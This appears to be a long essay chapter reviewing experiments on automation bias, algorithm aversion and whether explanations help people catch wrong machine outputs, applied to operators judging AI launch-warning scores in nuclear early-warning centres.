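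A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. On average, more automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 is weak evidence because it seems to be the average of only two experiments. Taking over from a machine that has stopped is also a different task from noticing that a working machine is wrong.

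### Checking an alarm against raw data

A closer test would keep the machine's verdict the same and vary only whether people can see the data behind it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, did this in four experiments with 256 participants. Students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system inspected containers. They could let a container pass or send it back, while also doing sums to order chemicals. The alarm went off for 80 per cent of bad containers and 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were real from 10 to 90 per cent by changing how many containers were bad.

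In the first experiment, the 56 students had only the alarm to go on. Of the 35 for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, which could not help them because they had no way to tell true alarms from false ones. An operator who sees only a score is in much the same position.

In the second experiment, 80 students could open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was correct. Unlike in the first experiment, no student ignored nearly all the alarms, and students checked most of them even when nine in ten were false. The table compares their results with the best possible results without the data, which come from treating every alarm the same way.

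| Share of alarms that were real | Best possible without data | Students who could check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% correct | 98% correct |
| 30% | 70% correct | 95% correct |
| 70% | 70% correct | 82% correct |
| 90% | 90% correct | 87% correct |

Access to data clearly helped people tell true alarms from false ones in the first three rows. In the last row, students did slightly worse than if they had accepted every alarm, presumably because they left some unanswered while they were busy. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier results that agree. Bustamante found in 2005 that people told true alarms from false ones better when they could check, in a system where only 18 per cent of alarms were real. Bliss reviewed his own studies and found that up to 52 per cent of participants treated nearly all alarms alike when they had no data, compared with at most 12 per cent when they had some.

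Checking took about eight seconds, during which students could not order chemicals. Where half or fewer of the alarms were real, they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Each order earned 1.5 points, so completing 14 fewer lost them about 21 points. A wrong decision about an alarm left them four points worse off than a right one. Where only one alarm in ten was real, checking gained them roughly 13 points compared with ignoring every alarm, which was less than they lost in orders. They evidently disliked ignoring an alarm that they could check. That habit would be useful in a warning centre, where missing an attack is far more serious than losing a few points.

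The third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and the 60 students checked only slightly less. The fourth went back to the shorter check but gave another 60 students an extra task. These students ignored most alarms when one in ten was real, and accepted most without checking when seven in ten were real. The extra task reduced checking more than the longer check did. This is worrying for nuclear warning, because a serious alarm brings telephone conferences, checklists and questions from superiors just when someone should be studying the sensor data.

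These students also had clearer data than real sensors usually provide. The heat image was never wrong, and one look was enough to settle the question. The experiments therefore show that people will check the data behind a verdict if they can, and that checking works when the answer is plain.

### Looking without seeing

The experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used a harder task. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, in which valves stuck, pipes leaked and sensors failed. After long training, 42 of the 56 students got an aid that diagnosed each fault. They could check its diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and the researchers had told them to, because the aid was not perfect. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

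Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the data were good enough and the students knew how to read them. Eleven of the 18 who went wrong had opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis, but they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down at the readings that contradicted the diagnosis.

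In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the flow on the screen had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

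These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the assumption that people will notice a contradiction in front of them. They also matter for how much safety a human check adds, which depends on whether the person and the machine err independently. In the first experiment, one of the 14 unaided students (7 per cent) got the fault wrong, compared with 43 per cent of those who had seen the wrong diagnosis. If these rates were typical, a designer who assumed independent errors would expect only about a sixth as many joint failures as would actually occur. The 7 per cent is a single student, so the true ratio could be quite different, but it is fairly clear that seeing the wrong diagnosis made errors more likely.

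The same experiment also shows why people want such aids. On ordinary faults, students with an aid were right almost every time, while those without were right 91 per cent of the time. At these rates, the aid would reduce overall accuracy only if it were wrong about more than one fault in five. But this comparison treats all errors as equally bad, and people would not do that with a report of a nuclear attack.

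Radiologists who use a learned classifier normally have the full image in front of them, so their work tests whether seeing the data is enough to catch the machine's errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 46 per cent.

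### Correct data on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly, and its data tapes recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. But crew members in the ship's control room had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter and called out that it was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who had the tapes when he led the Navy's investigation, thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident.

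The wrong identification came from a crew member, not a machine. The crew member had read a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport that the airliner had just left. From then on, the crew fitted later readings to that identification, much as the students remembered a normal nitrogen flow. A wrong verdict from a colleague can evidently do the same harm as one from a classifier.

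The way the ship displayed its data made this easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so a crew member had to read it as a number on a small console and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. After the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended further work on the displays.

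Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway later proposed another explanation. The computers that shared tracks among the ships had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had gone to a distant Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got a correct reading for the wrong aircraft. If this happened, the crew misread less than Fogarty supposed, but seeing the data still did not prevent their mistake.

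The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, correctly judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. According to Fogarty's report, he considered how close it would come, its lack of radar emissions, the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships, and how Iranian aircraft had behaved before. This plausibility check worked even without a firm identification.

### A wrong classification at the Patriot battery

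The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 had the opposite problem. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, and both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

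Engineers had written the classification rules by hand. The rules were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. Someone who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the symbol. But the board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, with more emphasis on generic threats than on spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise criticised the system's largely automatic operation and called for more operator involvement.

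More sensor data might not have saved the Tornado. The crew had about a minute, and they could have mistaken the track of a fast aircraft descending towards them for a missile's, just as the software misclassified it. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew might also have asked which Iraqi aircraft could have launched such a missile, but the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which made it harder to consult anyone who might have known.

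The Tornado case is a good reason to doubt that machine learning is what makes a verdict hard to question, because the verdict there came from a hand-written rule with an identifiable fault. The board could at least find the fault afterwards and recommend tighter rules, which would have been much harder with a neural network. Correct data may not be enough for people to catch an error either, and the *Vincennes* case is an equally good reason to doubt that they are. But people investigated both cases because they ended in disaster, and nobody has counted how often an Aegis crew looked at an altitude reading and held fire.

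### When data help

Seeing the data helps operators catch false alarms only if those alarms look different from real ones. Suppose an operator who studies a track judges it genuine for 95 per cent of real missiles and 10 per cent of sunlit clouds. When the operator judges a track false, the odds that it is a missile rather than a cloud fall to one eighteenth (0.05/0.90) of what they were. But if the false tracks come from software that imitates a real attack, as at NORAD in 1979, the operator will judge them genuine as often as real missiles, and studying them will leave the odds unchanged.

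Some differences take time to appear. An operator can't tell at once that a bright spot is standing still, and the absence of a radar detection may not mean much for ten or fifteen minutes. Eight-second checks are therefore weak evidence of what is possible in a nuclear alarm. A designer can save time by displaying the relevant comparison, such as an arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing, instead of two altitude readings that the operator must remember and subtract. The arrow is still data, because the operator can see what it measures, and it might have helped more on the *Vincennes* than any amount of additional information.

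Operators also need the skill to read the data, and they can lose it if software reads the data for them for years. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found no decline in students' ability to diagnose faults after a few hours with the aid, but they caution that skill loss usually develops over months and years.

In the spacecraft experiments, students without the aid read the data best in the cases the aid got wrong. An operator might therefore do better to study the track and commit to a judgement before seeing the classifier's score, so that the score cannot influence the reading. This would take time, perhaps too much for a short-range missile. It would also fail if the software had drawn the operator's attention to the track, because the operator would already know that the software had found something.

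### From the laboratory to the warning centre

In the alarm experiments, even the least reliable system was right about one alarm in ten. If a fraction *b* of the containers is bad, the share of alarms that are real is

0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

For one alarm in ten to be real, about 5 per cent of the containers must be bad. As the share of bad containers, *b*, falls towards zero, the share of alarms that are real does too, however good the alarm system is. No nuclear warning centre has ever registered a real nuclear attack.

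In the laboratory, people who see the data correctly identify more false alarms and more real ones. But in a warning centre, rejecting every alarm has always been correct, so the data matter mainly because they let an operator reject false alarms and still recognise a real attack.

Experiments on visual search give some reason to worry that people will miss rare events. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for particular objects missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A full-scale attack would be hard to overlook, but operators might miss the first missile or a small attack. The same effect could make a good classifier's errors harder to catch than a poor one's, because they are rarer.

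The laboratory results on whether people choose to check probably apply least well to warning crews. The students could decide whether to spend eight seconds on an image, whereas procedure requires crews to assess a serious alarm. The finding that people can complete a check without noticing a contradiction is more likely to apply, because requiring an officer to open a display doesn't ensure that the officer notices what is on it.

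Seeing a machine fail can help people catch its later errors. In the second spacecraft experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail earlier. Those who had seen a failure also checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session, even after their trust had partly recovered. Exercises could give warning crews this experience by including convincing false alarms. Nobody knows whether the effect of one failure lasts for months, or whether a failure in an exercise has as much effect as a real one. The organisers would also have to keep the invented alarms off the live displays, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

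Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, object more fundamentally. They doubt that anyone can predict performance in a reasonably complex system from experiments like these, because simple and complex systems differ in kind and not only in degree. In 2020 they reported that their own studies of complex work settings did not show the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. If they are right, it would be a mistake to expect 43 per cent of warning officers to accept a classifier's first serious error. The participants in the spacecraft experiments were students working alone, with days of training and no lives at stake. A warning crew has several trained people who can correct one another, although the crew of the *Vincennes* passed a wrong identification from one person to the next.

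The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that seeing the data does not guarantee that people will really check the machine's judgment, since students, radiologists and a naval crew have all failed in this way under very different conditions. A direct test would put serving warning crews through exercises in which some see only a score, some see the score with the track, and some judge the track before they see the score. The exercises would have to include simulated attacks as well as false alarms.

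## Whether explanations help people catch a wrong machine output

People can look at data that contradict a machine's output and fail to notice the contradiction. An explanation of the output might draw their attention to it. Experimenters can test this by measuring over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, with and without an explanation. They also have to measure under-reliance, the share of correct outputs that people reject, because an explanation that made people suspicious of every output would also reduce over-reliance.

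Many studies report only how often people decide correctly on average, and this can hide the answer. Suppose a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, and that people always decide correctly when they reject a wrong output. These invented numbers show what could happen:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90% | 94% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions overall | 88.5% | 91.3% |

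The explanation raises overall accuracy by almost three points, but people accept three in five wrong outputs instead of two in five. They also get worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, since the gap between how often they accept each shrinks from 50 points to 34.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether the heat map did nothing or helped with the AI's right answers and hurt with its wrong ones.

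Accuracy also rises whenever people defer more to a machine that is better than they are. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people spotted the fakes 51 per cent of the time when working alone and 75 per cent of the time with the AI and its explanations. The explanations seemed to help, but the AI alone was more accurate still, at 87 per cent.

### A readable model with a visible fault

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people who can see a rule can also see what is wrong with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and some versions counted six more features. Some participants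 could see these amounts, while others saw only its estimate.

The model did not account for how unusual it is for a small apartment to have many bathrooms. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's estimate. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated estimate than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants.

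People who saw the workings of the two-feature model did understand it better, as they predicted its estimates more accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted participants from the strange apartment. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people, supports this. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people moved further from the wrong estimate, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference.

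Readability did help the researchers, who spotted the large amount per bathroom and used it to design the trap. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. They had time and were looking for a weakness, like an engineer who reviews a warning system in peacetime. The participants were more like an operator during an alarm, and they did worse with the same information.

These participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to think hard. Trained officers might also find a four-line points table for missile launches less overwhelming than a list of regression coefficients. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that operators will notice a fault just because it is on the screen. The message about the unusual apartment was more useful, although it explained nothing about the model. A warning system could give a similar message if it could recognise inputs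 unlike its training data, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual.

### Explanations that make people agree

Gagan Bansal, who ran the production-line experiments on learning when to override an AI, also tested explanations of individual AI answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do best by always deferring to it. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants who had an AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

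On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw its main reasons reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which the averages concealed. But for book reviews, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see those mistakes and had learned to rely on the AI less.

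For the reviews, the researchers also tried highlights that one of them had chosen by hand. These might have been better explanations, but they made no significant difference. When the AI was unsure, the researchers tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. This resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence for and against each hypothesis, except that the AI's verdict stayed on the screen. People agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Because each review had only two possible answers, they must have been rejecting right verdicts as well as wrong ones.

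Professionals seem to be misled by wrong outputs too. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. For some cases the researchers deliberately used a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

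| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost because of the biased model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps could have reversed nearly two thirds of the loss or made it slightly worse.

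The University of Michigan reports that these maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the map was centred on bone, work out that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was relying on the patient's age instead of the lungs. An operator who saw a heat map highlight sunlit cloud would have to reason through similar steps in a few minutes.

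By contrast, DARPA's user studies suggested that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Both findings could be right if some explanations let people check an answer and others only make it more convincing.

### Cheap checks in a maze

The clearest favourable result fits that idea. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile if

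*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *L* is what a wrong answer would cost, and *c* is the effort of the check. An explanation then reduces over-reliance if it lowers *c* enough.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

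In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion, and they were more accurate overall. Tracing a line through such a maze is much less work than solving it. Written directions, with one word per step, described the same path but were tedious to follow and worked no better than no explanation.

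People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Because the AI was wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check was worth about 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. A warning officer has far more at stake, so by this reasoning should be very willing to check. But someone who checks can still miss the error. In the first spacecraft experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed.

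The most striking version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, although with so few people the true acceptance rate could be several per cent. But software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the answer itself, without a person checking. Such a display makes sense only where the software can detect a warning sign but cannot determine whether the answer is wrong. For example, a hand-written rule could mark a supposed missile in red if it had not moved for three minutes, and leave the operator to find out whether the tracking had failed.

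### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Designers can also build a system that makes people think, rather than rely on an explanation to prompt them. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing functions. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested them in 2021 with 199 people who chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In one design, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

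People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these forcing functions than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation at once. They gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct suggestions too. Part of the improvement therefore came from a general reluctance to follow the AI, which in a warning centre would mean doubting some warnings of real attacks.

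Crews in a warning centre follow procedures whether they like them or not, so unpopularity matters less there than in a consumer product. The extra effort and delay are a bigger concern, especially when the missile's flight is short.

The remaining apartment experiment gives some support to having people decide before they see a model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate all the prices before learning that there was a model. Seeing the model's workings then no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. The experiment had no group that saw the model from the start, so the only evidence that deciding first helped is a comparison with the other experiments.

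People who answer before seeing an AI's answer can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then got an explanation or another kind of help. When the AI was wrong, participants' first answers were right 203 times, and they changed 94 of these to wrong answers after seeing the AI's answer. They corrected only 19 of their 283 wrong answers. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers and changed 62 of 1,193 right answers to wrong ones.

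The help that followed had mixed effects on overall accuracy. Showing people the AI's confidence improved it significantly, but asking them for their own confidence did not, and neither did having the AI ask them reflective questions. Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy. Only 18 participants received each kind of help, so the ranking of the different kinds is not reliable.

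A warning centre could keep the benefit of having operators decide first by sending the operator's original reading up the chain with the classifier's score. If the operator then deferred to the classifier, as happened with almost half of the right answers above, the people on the conference call would still know that someone who looked only at the track had judged it false.

### The verifiability account

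Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of the researchers on Bansal's team, later proposed a reason for the disappointing results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so they expect explanations to help only rarely.

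The maze experiments fit this account best, because a path that crosses a wall proves that the answer is wrong. They also show that verification must take little effort, since the written directions allowed the same check and did not help. Highlighted words in a beer review also fit, because a reader can confirm that the reviewer called the beer "refreshing" but must still read the rest to find out whether the reviewer liked it.

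Participants could verify that the model's arithmetic for the apartments was correct, but this didn't help them judge whether anyone would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms. The message about the unusual layout directed them to a relevant fact that they could check at a glance, though it was not an explanation in the usual sense.

Jabbour's heat maps are harder for Fok and Weld's account to explain. A map that highlights bone density gives a clinician good reason to distrust the model's reasoning, but the patient may still have pneumonia. A clinician who understood this would have to set the model's answer aside and start again, which is difficult after seeing it. Fok and Weld's account can therefore explain the result only by separating evidence that the reasoning is bad from evidence that the answer is wrong. This distinction is useful for early warning, because an operator who learned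 that a classifier had ignored movement would know that its score was unsound, but not whether there was a missile.

The logic questions fit this account less neatly, because people followed wrong written arguments that a careful reader could have checked. A defender of the account can reply that checking the argument takes as much effort as answering the question. The danger is that a defender can explain any result this way, by saying that checking took too much effort whenever an explanation fails to help and little effort whenever it succeeds. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly avoided this problem by stating their main predictions before collecting the data. A stronger test would measure how long people take to check an answer with each explanation, and use those times to predict over-reliance in a new group.

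### Larger reviews and newer experiments

The experiments on apartments and reviews date from 2018 to 2021, when researchers typically explained simple formulas or small neural networks with tables and highlighted words. A current language model can write a fluent argument for almost any verdict. Such an argument may be easier to follow than a heat map without making the verdict easier to check. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may have little to do with how the model decided.

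In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had eighty people recruited online check factual claims using passages from a search engine or an explanation by a language model. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on them too much when they were wrong. Having the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false reduced this over-reliance, but still did not significantly outperform the search results, which are the closest thing in this experiment to a sensor display.

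The largest summary of research on people who work with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Neither showing people the AI's explanations nor showing them its confidence made a significant difference.

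This is good evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably improve overall performance. It is weaker evidence about catching errors, because the meta-analysis did not compare how often people accepted wrong outputs. It also put very different explanations, such as a path through a maze and highlighted pixels, into one category, so the average could hide a kind that works.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) comes closer to the right measure by reviewing 22 studies that tested whether people could accept an AI's right advice and reject its wrong advice. The interventions, which included explanations and training, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices.

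In 20 of the studies, some or all participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, so that researchers could count how many answers the advice changed. Answering first is also one of Buçinca's forcing functions. If it reduces over-reliance, as she found, these studies may underestimate over-reliance on a system that shows its verdict immediately, as a missile alarm does.

Experiments with professionals in realistic settings are rare, and most come from medicine. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2025) reports on 19 intensive-care physicians who treated simulated patients with sepsis while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. An AI recommended treatments, some of them unsafe, and gave explanations. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look longer at the accompanying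 explanations. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanation to find out what. This mildly supports the view that experts can question an output without the help of an explanation, at least when they have the patient in front of them.

Military researchers have tested displays that show what an automated assistant is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed these experiments for the US Department of Energy. Performance sometimes improved as the displays revealed more, but several experiments found little or no improvement in people's awareness of the situation. The displays also differed so much in content that they were hard to compare.

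One of these experiments, which Julia Wright and colleagues published in 2016, measured whether people caught the machine's errors. Participants guided a convoy while a program suggested changes of route, a third of them wrong. They rejected more of the wrong suggestions when the program gave its reasons, but much of this benefit disappeared when it added details about the information behind them. The apartment experiments had a similar result. Both suggest that an operator needs the one fact that counts against a verdict more than a full account of how the machine reached it.

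### What an operator could verify in minutes

Suppose again that a classifier reports a launch after a satellite's infrared sensor detects sunlight reflected off high clouds. The table lists some explanations that might accompany its score. The times in the table are rough guesses for a missile field far from the nearest radar.

| Explanation | How the operator could check it | What the check could settle |
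|---|---|---|
| It moves like a missile | Replay two or three minutes of infrared recording | Could show that nothing is moving |
| It started over a missile field | Look at the map, in seconds | Very little, since clouds pass over missile fields too |
| It resembles five earlier launches | Compare the images, times of day and position of the sun, in a minute or two | Could show that the resemblance is superficial |
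| The radars agree | Telephone the radar site, but only after ten minutes or so | A great deal, if the radar data are independent |
| Brightness contributed +0.42 | Confirm that the spot is bright | Very little, since both plumes and reflections are bright |
| The adversary is preparing to attack | Review intelligence reports, over hours or days | Nothing in time |

Checks that are equally easy can differ greatly in value. Suppose that 95 per cent of real missiles and 10 per cent of sunlit clouds would pass a test of movement. A pass then multiplies the odds of a missile rather than a cloud by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If 99 per cent of missiles and 90 per cent of the clouds that set off an alarm appear over a missile field, confirming the location multiplies the odds by only 1.1. An operator who did so might think the warning had been properly tested, even though the check added almost no evidence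 of a missile.

A designer who accepts the verifiability account would therefore show very few reasons and put the most revealing check first. Chatham House estimates that Petrov had 8 to 15 minutes, which is enough for several short checks, but the operator will also be on the telephone for much of that time. Replaying the recording automatically would take less effort from the operator than a menu of explanations, just as the highlighted path took less effort to follow than written directions.

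No explanation can verify an attack the way a path can verify the AI's answer to a maze. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right, but a track that passes every check may still come from a test launch or a simulation. Explanations can at best help operators refute a false alarm, and only if its cause shows up in something they can examine. In November 1979, a classifier's explanation could have described the simulated tracks as rising from missile fields, moving like missiles and heading for American targets, and every part of it would have matched the screen.

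## Whether opacity leads operators to defer or to distrust

An operator who cannot check a launch score in the time available still has to accept or reject it. Aguirre expects people to believe an AI that reports an attack, while Lu expects them to doubt it. Psychologists have evidence for both tendencies, which they call automation bias and algorithm aversion respectively. Algorithm aversion means preferring one's own judgement to a machine's advice even when the machine is more accurate.

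### Why people might accept an unexplained score, or ignore it

An officer who doubts a classifier's score of 0.91 can only tell a commander that it feels wrong, whereas one who doubts a radar track can point to an impossible speed on the screen. The classifier has probably handled thousands of fires and test launches correctly, and it uses more data than anyone could read in ten minutes, so the officer may reasonably assume that the score reflects something not shown on the screen. Even an officer who is neither lazy nor in awe of computers may therefore defer, because accepting the score is the better choice in most cases.

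The prediction that opacity leads to distrust is most convincing after the system has made a mistake. Once engineers knew that the moon had set off the alarm at Thule, staff could go on trusting the radar at other times. If a learned classifier reports an attack that isn't happening and nobody can find out why, operators don't know which of its other outputs to doubt, so they may doubt them all. Officers are also answerable for what they pass on, and few people like to vouch for something they don't understand. A crew that ignores the classifier won't be misled by its false alarms, but would also dismiss its report of a real attack.

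Both predictions could be true of the same crew. It might defer to a classifier for ten years and then ignore it for the next ten because of one false alarm.

### How much people accept, and how well they choose

Suppose a classifier produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and three operators decide which of them to accept.

| Operator | Accepts | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
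|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% of everything | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 |
| Sceptical | Half of everything | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| Discerning | 90% of right outputs, 30% of wrong ones | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 88 |

The trusting operator accepts far more outputs than the sceptical one, but neither can tell right outputs from wrong ones. A commander learns nothing from their decisions, because an output is 90 per cent likely to be right whether they accept or reject it. With the discerning operator, an accepted output is 96 per cent likely to be right and a rejected one 56 per cent. Most of this operator's rejections are still mistaken, because only 10 per cent of all outputs are wrong.

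An operator who accepted every output would make 90 correct decisions, two more than the discerning operator. The discerning operator accepts seven fewer wrong outputs but rejects nine right ones, so discernment is better only if accepting a wrong output is at least 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. In nuclear warning, either mistake could be catastrophic, and people disagree about which is worse.

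The case against machine-learned scores depends mainly on whether opacity makes people worse at telling accurate scores from inaccurate ones, but most experiments on deference and distrust measure only how much advice people accept.

### Evidence of deference

In the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists did far worse when an AI's suggestion was wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) gives results for three levels of experience, from which we can estimate how well each group told right suggestions from wrong ones. The table assumes that every wrong rating came from accepting a wrong suggestion. Mammograms have several possible ratings, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong rating. The last column therefore shows the maximum share of wrong suggestions that each group can have accepted.

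| Radiologists | Agreed with right suggestions | Accepted wrong suggestions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 55% |

If the true figures are close to these limits, the inexperienced radiologists resembled the trusting operator, accepting right and wrong suggestions equally often. The very experienced ones agreed with right suggestions just as often but accepted fewer wrong ones. There were only five of them, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They presumably did better because they could read the image. A warning officer who sees only a score has no image to read, so experience might help much less.

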